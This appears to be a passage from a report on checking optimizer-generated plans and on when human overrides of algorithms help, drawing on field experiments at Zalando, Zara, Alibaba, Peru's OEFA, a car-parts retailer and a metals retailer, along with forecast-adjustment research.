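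A simple count of pilots would not have exposed IndiGo's problem. Tripathi reports in the Hindustan Times that an internal government document put the airline's pilots at 4,575, which was 891 more than a common benchmark of six crews per aircraft required. The benchmark does not account for how many hours the rosters require each pilot to work or when pilots must rest. To find the problem, IndiGo would have had to test its winter schedule against the new rules. InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026), a notice to the stock exchanges from the airline's parent company, lists a warning to the company's chief operating officer for failing to assess the rules' effect adequately.

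The full inquiry report is confidential, and the published findings do not separate the effect of scheduling software from that of managers' targets. The IndiGo case is therefore better evidence about thin crew margins than about optimizers. The regulator now checks whether the airline has enough spare crew time instead of relying on its assurances.

### Checks before approval

A reviewer can start by asking for a page of summary figures that compare the plan with the organization's resources and promises. For a bus plan, these would include drivers needed and drivers available, the longest rides and walks, the number of students without a stop, and the number of buses scheduled to arrive after the bell. The reviewer should also ask for the assumptions behind the figures, such as the seconds allowed per stop, and how the figures change if those assumptions are wrong.

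Some faults in a plan are obvious once someone counts them. When Prismatic examined AlphaRoute's software, it found 335 cases in which one bus had to collect students from two or more schools with the same dismissal time. No bus could be at two schools at once, so some students would have to wait even if every bus ran on time.

A trial on part of the system can test a plan's assumptions. The district had planned to start with a small number of schools in August 2022, but instead changed everything a year later. It had also intended to run AlphaRoute's software alongside its old system through the fall of 2023. By contrast, UPS drove trial routes and tried ORION at one small center before introducing it everywhere. WDRB reports that the Louisville district has since used its next routing software on a summer program first, and planned the full rollout for the 2026–27 school year.

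A trial of ten buses on a quiet summer morning wouldn't show what happens when 40 buses arrive at a school together, but it would be enough to measure how long a stop takes and check whether drivers can follow the directions.

The people who will run the plan need time to review it while it can still be changed. In Louisville, that meant giving the coordinators draft routes in the spring and asking for objections. Their possible bias is a poor reason to leave them out, because others can check most of what they say. For example, if a coordinator complains that a bus is due an hour after dismissal, anyone can look up the time.

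After any edit, someone has to check the plan again, including the parts that weren't edited. Adding a stop at 7:15 can make the bus late on a later run to a school that starts at 9:40. Software should recalculate all the later runs and block publication of any route that no longer works. If staff have to make thousands of edits, the reviewer should treat the result as a new plan, because the approval was for the original.

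Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the plan and an alternative to use in its place. Louisville's principals could report problems but apparently had no way to delay the routes. By August, the district couldn't go back to the old routes, because they needed more drivers than it had and did not fit the new start times. To have an alternative ready, it would have had to set a date in the spring for deciding whether the new routes were good enough. Even in August, it could have postponed the first day of school. It lost a week anyway, and a postponement would have given the coordinators that week to work on the routes before any children were on the buses.

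## What field experiments show about overriding

People override an optimizer or algorithm when they change or reject its recommendation. Louisville's staff made some 5,000 overrides by adding stops to AlphaRoute's bus routes, and the company and the auditors still disagree about whether the added stops made the schedule worse or fixed it. Louisville has only one bus system, so nobody can see how the year would have gone without them. A retailer with thousands of products can estimate the effect of overrides by carrying out some of its staff's overrides, ignoring others at random, and comparing the profits.

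### Why the cases people change are different

People usually override a plan because something about it looks unusual, so the cases they change already differ from the rest. Suppose a dispatcher accepts the optimizer's routes on most days but changes them when it snows. Deliveries are late 5 percent of the time when he accepts the routes and 20 percent of the time when he changes them. If the original routes would have made 30 percent of deliveries late in the snow, his changes prevented a third of the late deliveries, but a manager who compared only the 5 and 20 percent figures might conclude that he had quadrupled the rate.

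The comparison can also make people's judgment look better than it is. A salesperson who overrides a recommended price only when the client sounds desperate will win most of those orders, but she might have won them at the recommended price too.

A randomized trial avoids both mistakes. The company records every override but, for a random selection of them, carries out the algorithm's recommendation anyway. Outside conditions such as snow affect both groups equally on average, so a difference in results that is too large for chance must come from the overrides.

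### What an average override is worth

The value of overriding depends on how often people are right and how much they gain or lose. Suppose an override gains 10 when it is right and loses 8 when it is wrong. If people are right 40 percent of the time, the average result is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8. A hundred overrides would lose 80 in total, even though 40 of them helped. To break even, people would have to be right about 44 percent of the time.

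The company could still gain by allowing some overrides. Suppose it can sort the hundred overrides into two halves, and people are right 60 percent of the time in one half and 20 percent in the other. Each override in the better half gains 2.8 on average, and each one in the worse half loses 4.4. Allowing only the better half gains 140, while banning all of them gains nothing. Knowing which overrides tend to be right is more useful than knowing the average across all of them.

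### Car parts with no sales history

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its buyers decide which parts to stock in stores across the country. A car model has about 30,000 parts, few of which fit any other model, and customers won't wait for a part that is out of stock. But the retailer can't stock everything, because demand is so low that its inventory turns over only about once a year.

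The retailer had built an algorithm that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales. It recommended dropping parts that were selling poorly so that the store could use the shelf space for something else. The buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, reports that the retailer wanted to know whether the buyers were protecting their pride or knew something useful.

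In a 12-month trial of more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. They raised it by more than 23 percent for products that were new to the market and still growing in sales, but lowered it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, which made up the vast majority.

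Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that the algorithm has no sales history for a new part, while a buyer can ask the supplier about it. During a car's warranty period, dealerships make repairs with parts from the original manufacturers, such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore see which parts are failing before the retailer sells any. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time.

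The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, since it randomized the overrides and not the conversations. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm may have been too quick to recommend removing new parts. Every override in this trial kept a part that the algorithm had recommended removing, so a rule against removing new parts might have done as well as the buyers, without any help from Bosch. To tell the two explanations apart, the retailer would also have had to keep some new parts that its buyers were willing to drop.

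### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm price most of its products. Every week the software forecasts how much of each product would sell in each country at 15 possible discounts, and an optimizer then chooses the discounts that maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits prevent the optimizer from changing a price too much from one week to the next. Category managers, who each handle a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override its choices by proposing a larger discount. These overrides covered about 7 percent of prices and 15 percent of revenue.

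The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data. But they also propose the same discount in every country, because they have too many products to set discounts country by country (the average category contains about 39,000). Suppose a coat sells at full price in Norway but needs a 40 percent discount in Spain. The algorithm can set the two prices separately, whereas a manager who wants to clear the Spanish stock also discounts the coat by 40 percent in Norway.

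Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two trials in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* in which Zalando blocked managers' discounts. Three of the four authors worked for the company. The first trial was a pilot on overrides that seemed likely to do badly. For each override, they used Zalando's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They then ranked the overrides by the difference and took the worse half, which gave them 32,897 products in 12 countries. They randomized by groups of similar products, because discounting one boot can take sales from another. The pilot ran for 15 days without the managers' knowledge.

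The larger trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, however promising it looked. Across all products, including the great majority that managers had not overridden, blocking had no significant effect on revenue or profit. The table shows the effect on the overridden products.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
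|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worse half by prediction | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger trial: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Larger trial: worse half by prediction | −27% | −21% | +10% (not significant) |
| Larger trial: better half by prediction | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The last row is the best evidence that some of the managers' overrides helped, because blocking the better half of them cut profit on those products by about a third. The average alone does not show this loss.

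The evidence against the worse half is weaker than the pilot suggests. The 237 percent increase in profit was so large partly because profit started low, with some of the products making a loss overall while the overrides were in place. The worse half of the overrides in the larger trial were roughly the same kind as those in the pilot, but blocking them raised profit by only 10 percent, which could easily be chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of overridden products in that trial.

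Both trials were also short for a business whose stock goes out of fashion. Managers often propose discounts because they expect to be left with unsold stock. Blocking a discount can raise profit for two weeks and still leave the company with coats it has to sell at half price in the spring.

The company's own forecasts could identify the good overrides, which shouldn't be possible if managers chose better discounts because they knew something the forecasts left out. Huelden and colleagues think the safety limits explain this. Suppose a 50 percent discount is best according to the forecast, but the optimizer may not go beyond 30 percent this week. A manager may choose 50 percent. Exceeding the limit is probably safe when her choice matches the forecast, and more likely to be a mistake when it doesn't. The researchers didn't test this idea directly. If it is right, some of the managers' contribution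 came from being allowed to exceed the optimizer's limits.

### Matching people with difficult cases

At OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, legal analysts bring charges against companies, assess their replies and draft the decisions. They normally have nine months from the notice of charges, which can be extended once by three months. If they miss the deadline, the agency must drop the case. Team leaders used to assign the cases. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and was hiring dozens of temporary analysts, so it tried using an optimizer to assign cases instead.

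The optimizer assigned cases to maximize the number finished, given each analyst's capacity and the expected time for each stage of a case. It also spread the work more evenly than the managers did. OEFA produced 100 possible assignments and chose the one with the highest projected output.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, compared the optimizer with the managers. The optimizer first drew up a list of cases for each analyst. For a random group of analysts, the agency then erased the lists and asked managers to assign those cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 1,405 cases and included 39 analysts whose managers assigned their work and 56 who received the optimizer's lists.

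Analysts with the optimizer's lists were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year than analysts with the managers' lists. The average completion rate was 40 percent, and the gap amounts to about 42 fewer completed cases among the 833 on the optimizer's lists. There was no clear difference in fines or appeals, so there was no sign that analysts with the managers' lists were rushing.

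The evidence for this effect is moderate. By one test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Without adjusting for differences between the analysts and cases, the estimate is 4.3 points and not statistically significant. The agency also cancelled more of the managers' lists than the optimizer's before the work began (seven of 46, against two of 58). And the managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, so they may have assigned cases more carefully than they would across the whole agency.

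The result probably occurred because managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. In the managers' group, an experienced analyst's cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. Under the optimizer, the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. Most of the loss in completions also seems to have come from complex cases, although this evidence is weaker.

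An even split can waste time. Suppose two analysts have 20 working days for two complex cases and two simple ones.

| | Complex case | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst | 10 days | 4 days |
| New analyst | 30 days | 5 days |

If each analyst gets one simple case and one complex case, the experienced analyst finishes both in 14 days, but the new analyst finishes only the simple one in time. If the experienced analyst takes both complex cases and the new analyst takes both simple ones, they finish all four.

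Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to knowledge that is hard to record, such as how well someone writes or works under pressure. That may be part of it, but the difference they measured was in years of legal experience, which the agency had on record. The optimizer also ran in June, before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts on its lists, so it couldn't match them with suitable cases. A better planning model, run two months later, might have removed much of the managers' advantage.

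The same software also suggested a completion date for each case, and the agency showed these dates for a random selection of cases. Showing a date raised the chance of finishing on time by about 4 percentage points. The benefit was clear only for cases that managers had assigned. It was about 5 points for those cases, compared with less than 1 point for cases on the optimizer's lists. Some of the benefit may come from analysts doing the dated cases before the others, which would not increase the agency's output.

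The managers in Peru never saw the optimizer's lists, so they didn't override anything. The trial compared two ways of assigning all the work. It didn't test what happens when managers receive a proposed list and can swap a few cases.

### Advice from a model of yourself

A pricing algorithm at an American metals retailer had no information that its users lacked. The company buys aluminum and steel, cuts them to order and has no price list, so its 17 salespeople set a price for every request. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a separate model of each salesperson from 16 months of past prices. Each model estimated how much that person usually charged for a given weight, metal cost, amount of cutting and type of client. It used no data on which prices clients had accepted, so it could only imitate the salesperson's habits, good and bad.

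The trial ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes containing 4,142 separately priced items. A salesperson first entered her own price as usual and then received an email. For about 60 percent of quotes, chosen at random, the email showed her model's price beside her own, and she could accept it, keep hers or enter another. For the rest, the email showed only her own price, so that salespeople had a reason to reconsider the price in both groups.

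Average profit per item was $105.11 with the model's price and $94.16 without it, an increase of more than 11 percent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes, and the profit on each accepted item hardly changed.

The researchers argue that people can do better by following a model that imitates them because the model doesn't share their inconsistency. A salesperson might charge different prices for the same order on different days for no good reason. After a day when clients had accepted many quotes, for example, the salespeople tended to charge less. They were also less likely to move towards the model's price, perhaps because they felt more confident. One salesperson said he was unlikely to follow the recommendation because he had already "considered everything there is to consider".

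The detailed figures make the size of the gain harder to believe. Salespeople who saw the model's price moved their own price towards it on 19 percent of items. But those who didn't see it moved their price in the same direction on 14 percent, so the recommendation affected only a small share of prices. Clients accepted 50 percent of items in the group with recommendations and 43 percent in the group without, and most of that gap came from items whose prices nobody had changed.

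| What the salesperson did with the price | Accepted, with recommendation | Accepted, without |
|---|---|---|
| Left it alone | 51.9% | 45.4% |
| Lowered it | 53.2% | 31.7% |
| Raised it | 40.7% | 35.8% |

A client who received the salesperson's original price couldn't have known that a model had recommended another. The two groups of unchanged items aren't quite comparable, because salespeople in the recommendation group changed the prices of more items. But even if clients would have rejected every one of those extra items at the original price, this would explain less than half of the gap. Part of the 11 percent may therefore be luck.

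Salespeople sometimes moved a price away from the recommendation after seeing it, and clients accepted 56 percent of these items, an above-average share. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that these may be "broken-leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A model might predict well whether someone will go to the movies tonight but fail if that person broke a leg this morning. Similarly, a salesperson might hear on the phone that the client needs the metal by Friday. But there were only 101 of these items, and the salespeople chose them, so the figure has the same weakness as the example of the dispatcher's snowy days.

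The researchers also simulated other ways of setting prices, using an estimate of how clients respond to prices. Letting the models price everything would have raised expected profit by 4.9 percent. Using another program to decide whether the model or the salesperson should price each quote would have raised it by 7.8 percent. That program sent the salespeople the more complex quotes, such as those with many items or metal that needed cutting.

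### What did the person know?

The trials are easier to compare if we ask what people knew that the algorithm had no data on, and whether the organization could have given the algorithm that information.

| Trial | What people had that the algorithm lacked | What the organization could do |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts | Suppliers' views on demand for new parts | Let buyers change the demand forecast |
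| Zalando | Knowledge of trends, and permission to exceed the safety limits | Relax a limit when the forecast and the manager agree |
| Peru | Knowledge of who could handle a complex case | Put experience in the planning model |
| Metals | What the client said on the phone | Send unusual quotes to a salesperson |

People did well where they had information of this kind and badly where they mostly had opinions about data the algorithm already used. A buyer who keeps a ten-year-old part on the shelf has little information except past sales, which the algorithm has for every store.

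Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) later tested one of the remedies in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Buyers at a car-parts chain could change the demand forecast, and an algorithm then worked out what to stock. This raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's earlier trial, buyers who overruled the final recommendation lowered profitability by a similar amount. This may be because buyers learn about demand from talking to suppliers, but not about the best use of shelf space, and changing the forecast uses only what they know. But the two trials were run at different times with different tasks, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

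Even in this trial, which covered 17,476 products, much of the buyers' effort achieved little. Kesavan and colleagues found that nearly all the extra profit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. For many low earners, the changes slightly reduced profit. Yet among established products, buyers changed 79 percent of forecasts in the lower-earning half, close to the 82 percent they changed in the higher-earning half.

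Useful knowledge can also fail to improve a forecast, because every human change adds some error of its own. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is always wrong by 10 units, too high half the time and too low half the time, and a buyer always moves it by 10. Moving it the right way removes the error, and moving it the wrong way raises the error to 20. Forecasters often square the error, which penalizes large mistakes heavily. The algorithm scores 100 every time and the buyer scores 0 or 400, so she has to be right 75 percent of the time to match the algorithm on average.

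Kesavan and colleagues give the general rule. If e is the algorithm's error and a is the buyer's adjustment, then:

variance of the new error = variance of e + variance of a + 2 × covariance of e and a

The covariance is negative when buyers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their adjustments reduce the variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half the variance of a. In the trial, the adjustments had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance with the error of about −2,065. They therefore added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, twice the size of the covariance, for a net reduction of nearly 1,770. The amount they added offset more than half of the amount they removed.

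People also seem to be poor at noticing when they have information an algorithm lacks. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a research overview in *Management Science*, describes three experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to settle on the same compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had such information. Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 sales and a shop manager predicts 120. If she has just heard about a festival next door, she should probably stay near 120, but if she only has a hunch, she should move close to 100. If she always settles on 110, she gives up too much of her forecast when she knows about the festival and too little when she has only a hunch.

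Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them distinguish these situations. Showing them how the calculation works is a fuller explanation, but it led people to reject sound advice in the forecasting experiment with averages and neural networks. A manager who sees that the inputs are past sales, price and season can work out that the festival isn't among them.

The algorithm's own behaviour can also help reviewers decide when to override it. The same overview describes a field experiment on loan applications in which people and algorithms together did better than either alone. The benefit was greater when people overrode recommendations after noticing that the algorithm was inconsistent. Reviewers who do this need only a reason to think that a particular recommendation is unreliable, not private knowledge about the applicant.

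### What a short trial can miss

These organizations can run trials because they make the same kind of decision many times and can measure the result within a year, often within days. A company that is closing half its warehouses makes that decision once, and by the time it knows whether the plan was good, it can't try an alternative.

Most of the algorithms were also good before the trials started, probably because a company with poor software wouldn't risk ignoring its staff for a year. The software at Tapestry, the fashion company, was good on average too. Peru's optimizer was the least proven of those tested, and the one that did worse than people overall. A reviewer with a new system should therefore be careful about applying the results from Zalando or the car-parts retailer to it.

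Trials can also miss what happens when people get used to having their decisions ignored. Zalando's category managers kept studying their products during the pilot because they thought their discounts would be used. If the company blocked half of those discounts every week, some managers might stop looking closely, and the good overrides could disappear along with the bad ones.

Rare disasters are an even harder problem. Suppose that one in a thousand of the overrides that lose 0.8 on average also prevents a loss of 1,000, such as from an absurd price on a best-selling product or a route across a closed bridge. This raises the average by 1, to a gain of 0.2. But a trial of 500 overrides has about a 60 percent chance of containing no such case, and it would then probably show that overriding loses money.

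## Setting rules for changing the plan

Most companies want to allow some overrides, because a ban would stop the bad ones but also the rare one that keeps a truck off a closed bridge, and allowing every override would let people make many plans worse on a hunch. They therefore have to decide who may change a plan and by how much, which cases people should see, what reasons they must give, and how to score the results.

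### Who may change the plan

The most experienced person may not be the best one to decide when to change a plan. In Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (2022), a company's IT support workers solved problems both with and without an algorithm's help. Only workers with a moderate amount of experience did significantly better with the algorithm. The most experienced workers were the best at spotting its mistakes, but they also rejected its good advice, partly because they felt answerable for what might happen if they accepted it.

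The study compares each worker's results with and without the algorithm, so it shows who gained most from using it. Veterans may still have been the best workers overall, so taking away their right to override the algorithm would be a mistake. Promising not to blame anyone for following a sound recommendation that turns out badly might help more.

The interests of the person changing the plan matter too. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, citing Business Insider, describes managers who repeatedly overrode a new system for assigning staff, particularly when it seemed to threaten their own area's output. Suppose an optimizer moves five people from packing to loading because trucks are waiting. The packing manager loses output and gains nothing, so she has a reason to refuse even if the warehouse would benefit. But she may also know that loading has no room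 for five more people. She should be able to object, and someone responsible for both areas should decide.

### Small changes and upward changes

Demand forecasts are a good place to study how large a change should be, because a company can later compare both the original forecast and the changed one with actual sales. It doesn't need a randomized trial. (One catch is that a shop can't sell more than it has in stock, so a forecast that was too low can look right.)

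Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it and more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic.

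Small changes to a forecast can do harm. Suppose a product sells either 90 or 110 units a week, with equal probability, and the software always forecasts 100, so the squared error is 100 every week. After a week of 110 sales, a planner raises the forecast to 105, and the average squared error rises to 125. Later, a promotion adds 50 units to sales. The planner knows about it and forecasts 140 instead of 100, which cuts the average squared error from 2,600 to 200. People usually have a reason for making a large change, whereas a small one may be a reaction to noise.

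By this measure, one good change makes up for 96 pointless small ones, so much of the harm from small changes may be the time they take. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a lighter account of the same research, reports that forecasters at a food manufacturer changed 91 percent of the software's forecasts. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. A retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8 percent of their more than 26,000 weekly forecasts, but that was still about 520 changes each per week.

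A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, is less encouraging about changes in general. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. In a conference summary of this work, Fildes and Goodwin say that planners sometimes change a forecast merely because the previous one was badly wrong.

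A company could ask for a reason for every change, which would probably deter many of the small ones. This seems safer than ignoring any change below 10 percent and demanding more evidence for increases, because a planner who wants to add 6 percent might then add 10 to get past the rule.

### A cap on changes

One can also argue for the opposite rule, which allows small changes and forbids large ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted changes made little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than a lot of it. Their own forecasts also improved as a result.

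They did better because the algorithm was better than they were. Suppose people's own forecasts are wrong by 20 on average. Suppose also that half of these people use the algorithm if they can't change its forecasts, and all of them use it if they can make small changes, which add 1 to its error.

| Algorithm's average error | No changes allowed, half use it | Small changes allowed, all use it |
|---|---|---|
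| 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 30 | 25 | 31 |

Acceptance doubles in both rows, but in the second row the higher acceptance makes the forecasts worse. A company should therefore check whether its algorithm forecasts more accurately than its staff before trying to persuade them to use it.

A cap also blocks large changes, which helped most in the four companies. With a limit of 5 units, the planner could still make the pointless change to 105, but would have to leave the promotion forecast 45 units short. If people won't use the software without some freedom to change its plans, a company could let them make small changes freely and require a stated reason and a colleague's agreement for large ones.

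### Why Zara's managers cut prices

Limits on who may override a plan, and by how much, don't help people who misunderstand the plan's goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied this problem at the fashion retailer Zara, which used an algorithm to recommend prices for its end-of-season sales. The algorithm was designed to maximize revenue, and one manager in each country made the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the algorithm raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

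In the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61 percent of the algorithm's price recommendations, and those in franchise countries followed 46 percent. Managers often cut a price when the algorithm recommended leaving it alone. The median recommendation was no cut, while the median decision was a cut of about 20 percent.

Before the algorithm, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. They cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. The new screen still showed the stock figures prominently, and managers seem to have kept using the old rule. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, they were about one percentage point more likely to override the algorithm.

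Suppose a store has 100 shirts marked down from 20 to 16. It will sell 75 of them at 16 and take in 1,200, whereas cutting the price to 10 would sell them all but take in only 1,000. A manager who sees the 25 unsold shirts and cuts the price to 10 loses the store 200 in revenue.

Workload affected the two groups differently. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price group made an override 2.6 percentage points more likely. In franchise countries, it made an override 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. So some busy managers may go back to a familiar shortcut, while others may leave more of the work to an algorithm.

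In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the screen, showing clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at normal prices. For the shirts, the score would be 60 at the higher price and 50 at the lower one. Adding the score had no significant effect on adherence. In 2012 Zara also showed managers their own score from the same week of the previous year, and adherence in the franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with the other countries. Managers probably needed the earlier score to judge whether a score such as 60 was good.

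Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Managers in the comparison countries had helped design the new screen, and doing so may have affected them too. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by nearly 5 points among those who had followed the most. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

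IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) adds that managers who overrode the algorithm more frequently took in less revenue. But managers also overrode it more when stock was selling slowly, and slow sales reduce revenue whether or not managers override. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that following the algorithm raised revenue.

### Boxes that workers will use

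Unlike Zara, which changed what its managers saw, the Chinese company Alibaba changed the recommendations. An algorithm in its warehouses tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. In slides about the study, Imdahl reports that roughly three quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and that packing then took about 50 percent longer.

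Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the instructions. Sometimes workers had better information. The algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so a worker could see that a coat would fit in a smaller box. In other cases, workers were unable or unwilling to pack as instructed, for instance because the items fitted only in one awkward arrangement.

The researchers used past data to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box, and had a new algorithm change the instructions for those orders in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted orders, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and reduced average packing time by 4.5 percent.

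Some of the fall in switching is automatic, because a worker whose instructions already specify a larger box has less reason to switch. The time saved is better evidence that the change was useful. But the change may also have wasted cardboard and truck space, because workers using the old algorithm did not switch to a larger box for about 70 percent of the targeted orders.

### Advice for people who may not follow it

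An optimizer normally assumes that people will carry out the whole plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, work out what the optimizer should recommend if people won't.

Suppose routing software can recommend route A or route B to a driver. Route A is worth 10 if the driver follows the next instruction and 0 if not, while route B is always worth 7. Route A is the best plan if the driver is certain to follow the instruction. If drivers follow instructions only 60 percent of the time, route A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the software should recommend B. Recommending A makes sense only if drivers follow instructions more than 70 percent of the time.

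In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done:

actual behaviour = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × usual practice

One might expect the result to fall somewhere between the result of the recommended plan and that of usual practice, but it can be worse than either. Imagine a doctor who could use a new treatment that works slightly better than the usual one, provided that the follow-up care is right. The doctor's habitual follow-up care would harm patients on the new treatment. With numbers from one of the paper's examples, the average result changes with adherence like this:

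| Adherence | Average result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

At 50 percent adherence, the doctor often starts the new treatment and then gives the wrong follow-up care. It is better not to recommend the new treatment unless adherence is above 95 percent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in other examples the loss can be arbitrarily large.

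They also give an efficient way to find the best recommendation for a given level of adherence. This recommendation never does worse than usual practice, since the software can always recommend usual practice. Partial adherence sometimes gives a better result than either the recommended plan or usual practice, but only when neither is optimal.

The method needs a good estimate of adherence, and it doesn't account for why people depart from the advice. A driver who ignores an instruction because the road is flooded is improving the plan. Adherence can also change. If clearer directions raised it from 60 to 80 percent, route A would be worth 8 and would again be the better recommendation. But a company that always recommends B will never see whether its drivers have become better at following A, so it should find out why they miss the instruction before settling on B.

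### Which cases should go to a person

A company with thousands of plans a day can't have someone review them all, but it could send people the ones the software is unsure about. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this approach in fact-checking, where people judged statements with the help of an AI's predictions. The researchers found it best to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

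This rule works less well when the software is missing information. If the workshop's planning model leaves out the promise of 50 tables, the optimizer's calculation still involves no uncertainty, so nobody would see the plan before it broke the promise.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, information about the case that the AI lacked, or both. The extra information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the predictions did not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that the benefit of an AI's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. If a buyer and an algorithm both rely on last year's sales, their agreement is little more reassuring than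 either opinion alone.

So a company should also send people cases where they probably know something the software doesn't, such as new products and orders from unusual clients. Adding a few cases at random makes sense too, because some faults will appear in cases that neither rule would select.

### Asking what the person knows

Even people who have useful information often combine it badly with an algorithm's prediction. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues report experiments in which people predicted demand for 20 products. Participants habitually made the same compromise with the algorithm, which raised their errors by 20 to 61 percent. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used cut errors by 25 percent. In a third experiment, the researchers discouraged averaging and encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis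 of their private information, which cut errors by 34 percent.

Averaging can fail even if people choose the weights carefully. Suppose the algorithm predicts 100 sales. A shop manager would normally expect 90, but she knows about a festival that should add 30, so she predicts 120. If the algorithm is better at predicting ordinary weeks, the best forecast is 100 + 30 = 130, which no average of 100 and 120 can reach.

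An override form could therefore ask "What information do you have that isn't in the algorithm's inputs, and how much difference will it make?" It should not ask for the manager's own forecast. She would enter "festival on Saturday, +30". A list of the algorithm's inputs beside the question would help her notice if her reason, such as last week's poor sales, was already among them.

The form should also include a question about how long the reason will last. A festival affects sales for one weekend, while a new competitor across the street may affect them for years.

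### Scoring the changes

Doherty (2024) describes "forecast value added", a measure forecasters use to evaluate each point at which a person changes a forecast. A company compares the forecast's error before and after each change.

| Who set the forecast | Forecast | Error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 30 | |
| Shop manager | 125 | 5 | 25 |
| Sales director | 140 | 10 | −5 |

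One week is too short to judge by, but if the director's changes usually make the forecast worse, the company can drop that step. It should also convert the errors into money where it can. In one of the car-parts trials, most of the profit from people's changes came from a few products, and a score that counts every product equally would be misleading in a case like that.

Prices and routes are harder to score than forecasts because a company sees the result of only the price or route it uses. When people override recommendations, the company can learn how the originals would have performed by carrying out a random share of them, as in the trials of overrides. Otherwise, even a sensible person may never discover that they are wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan about decisions such as whether to take a biopsy. A doctor who overrules a machine's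 advice to take one doesn't find out whether the advice was right, and may therefore keep overruling good advice indefinitely.

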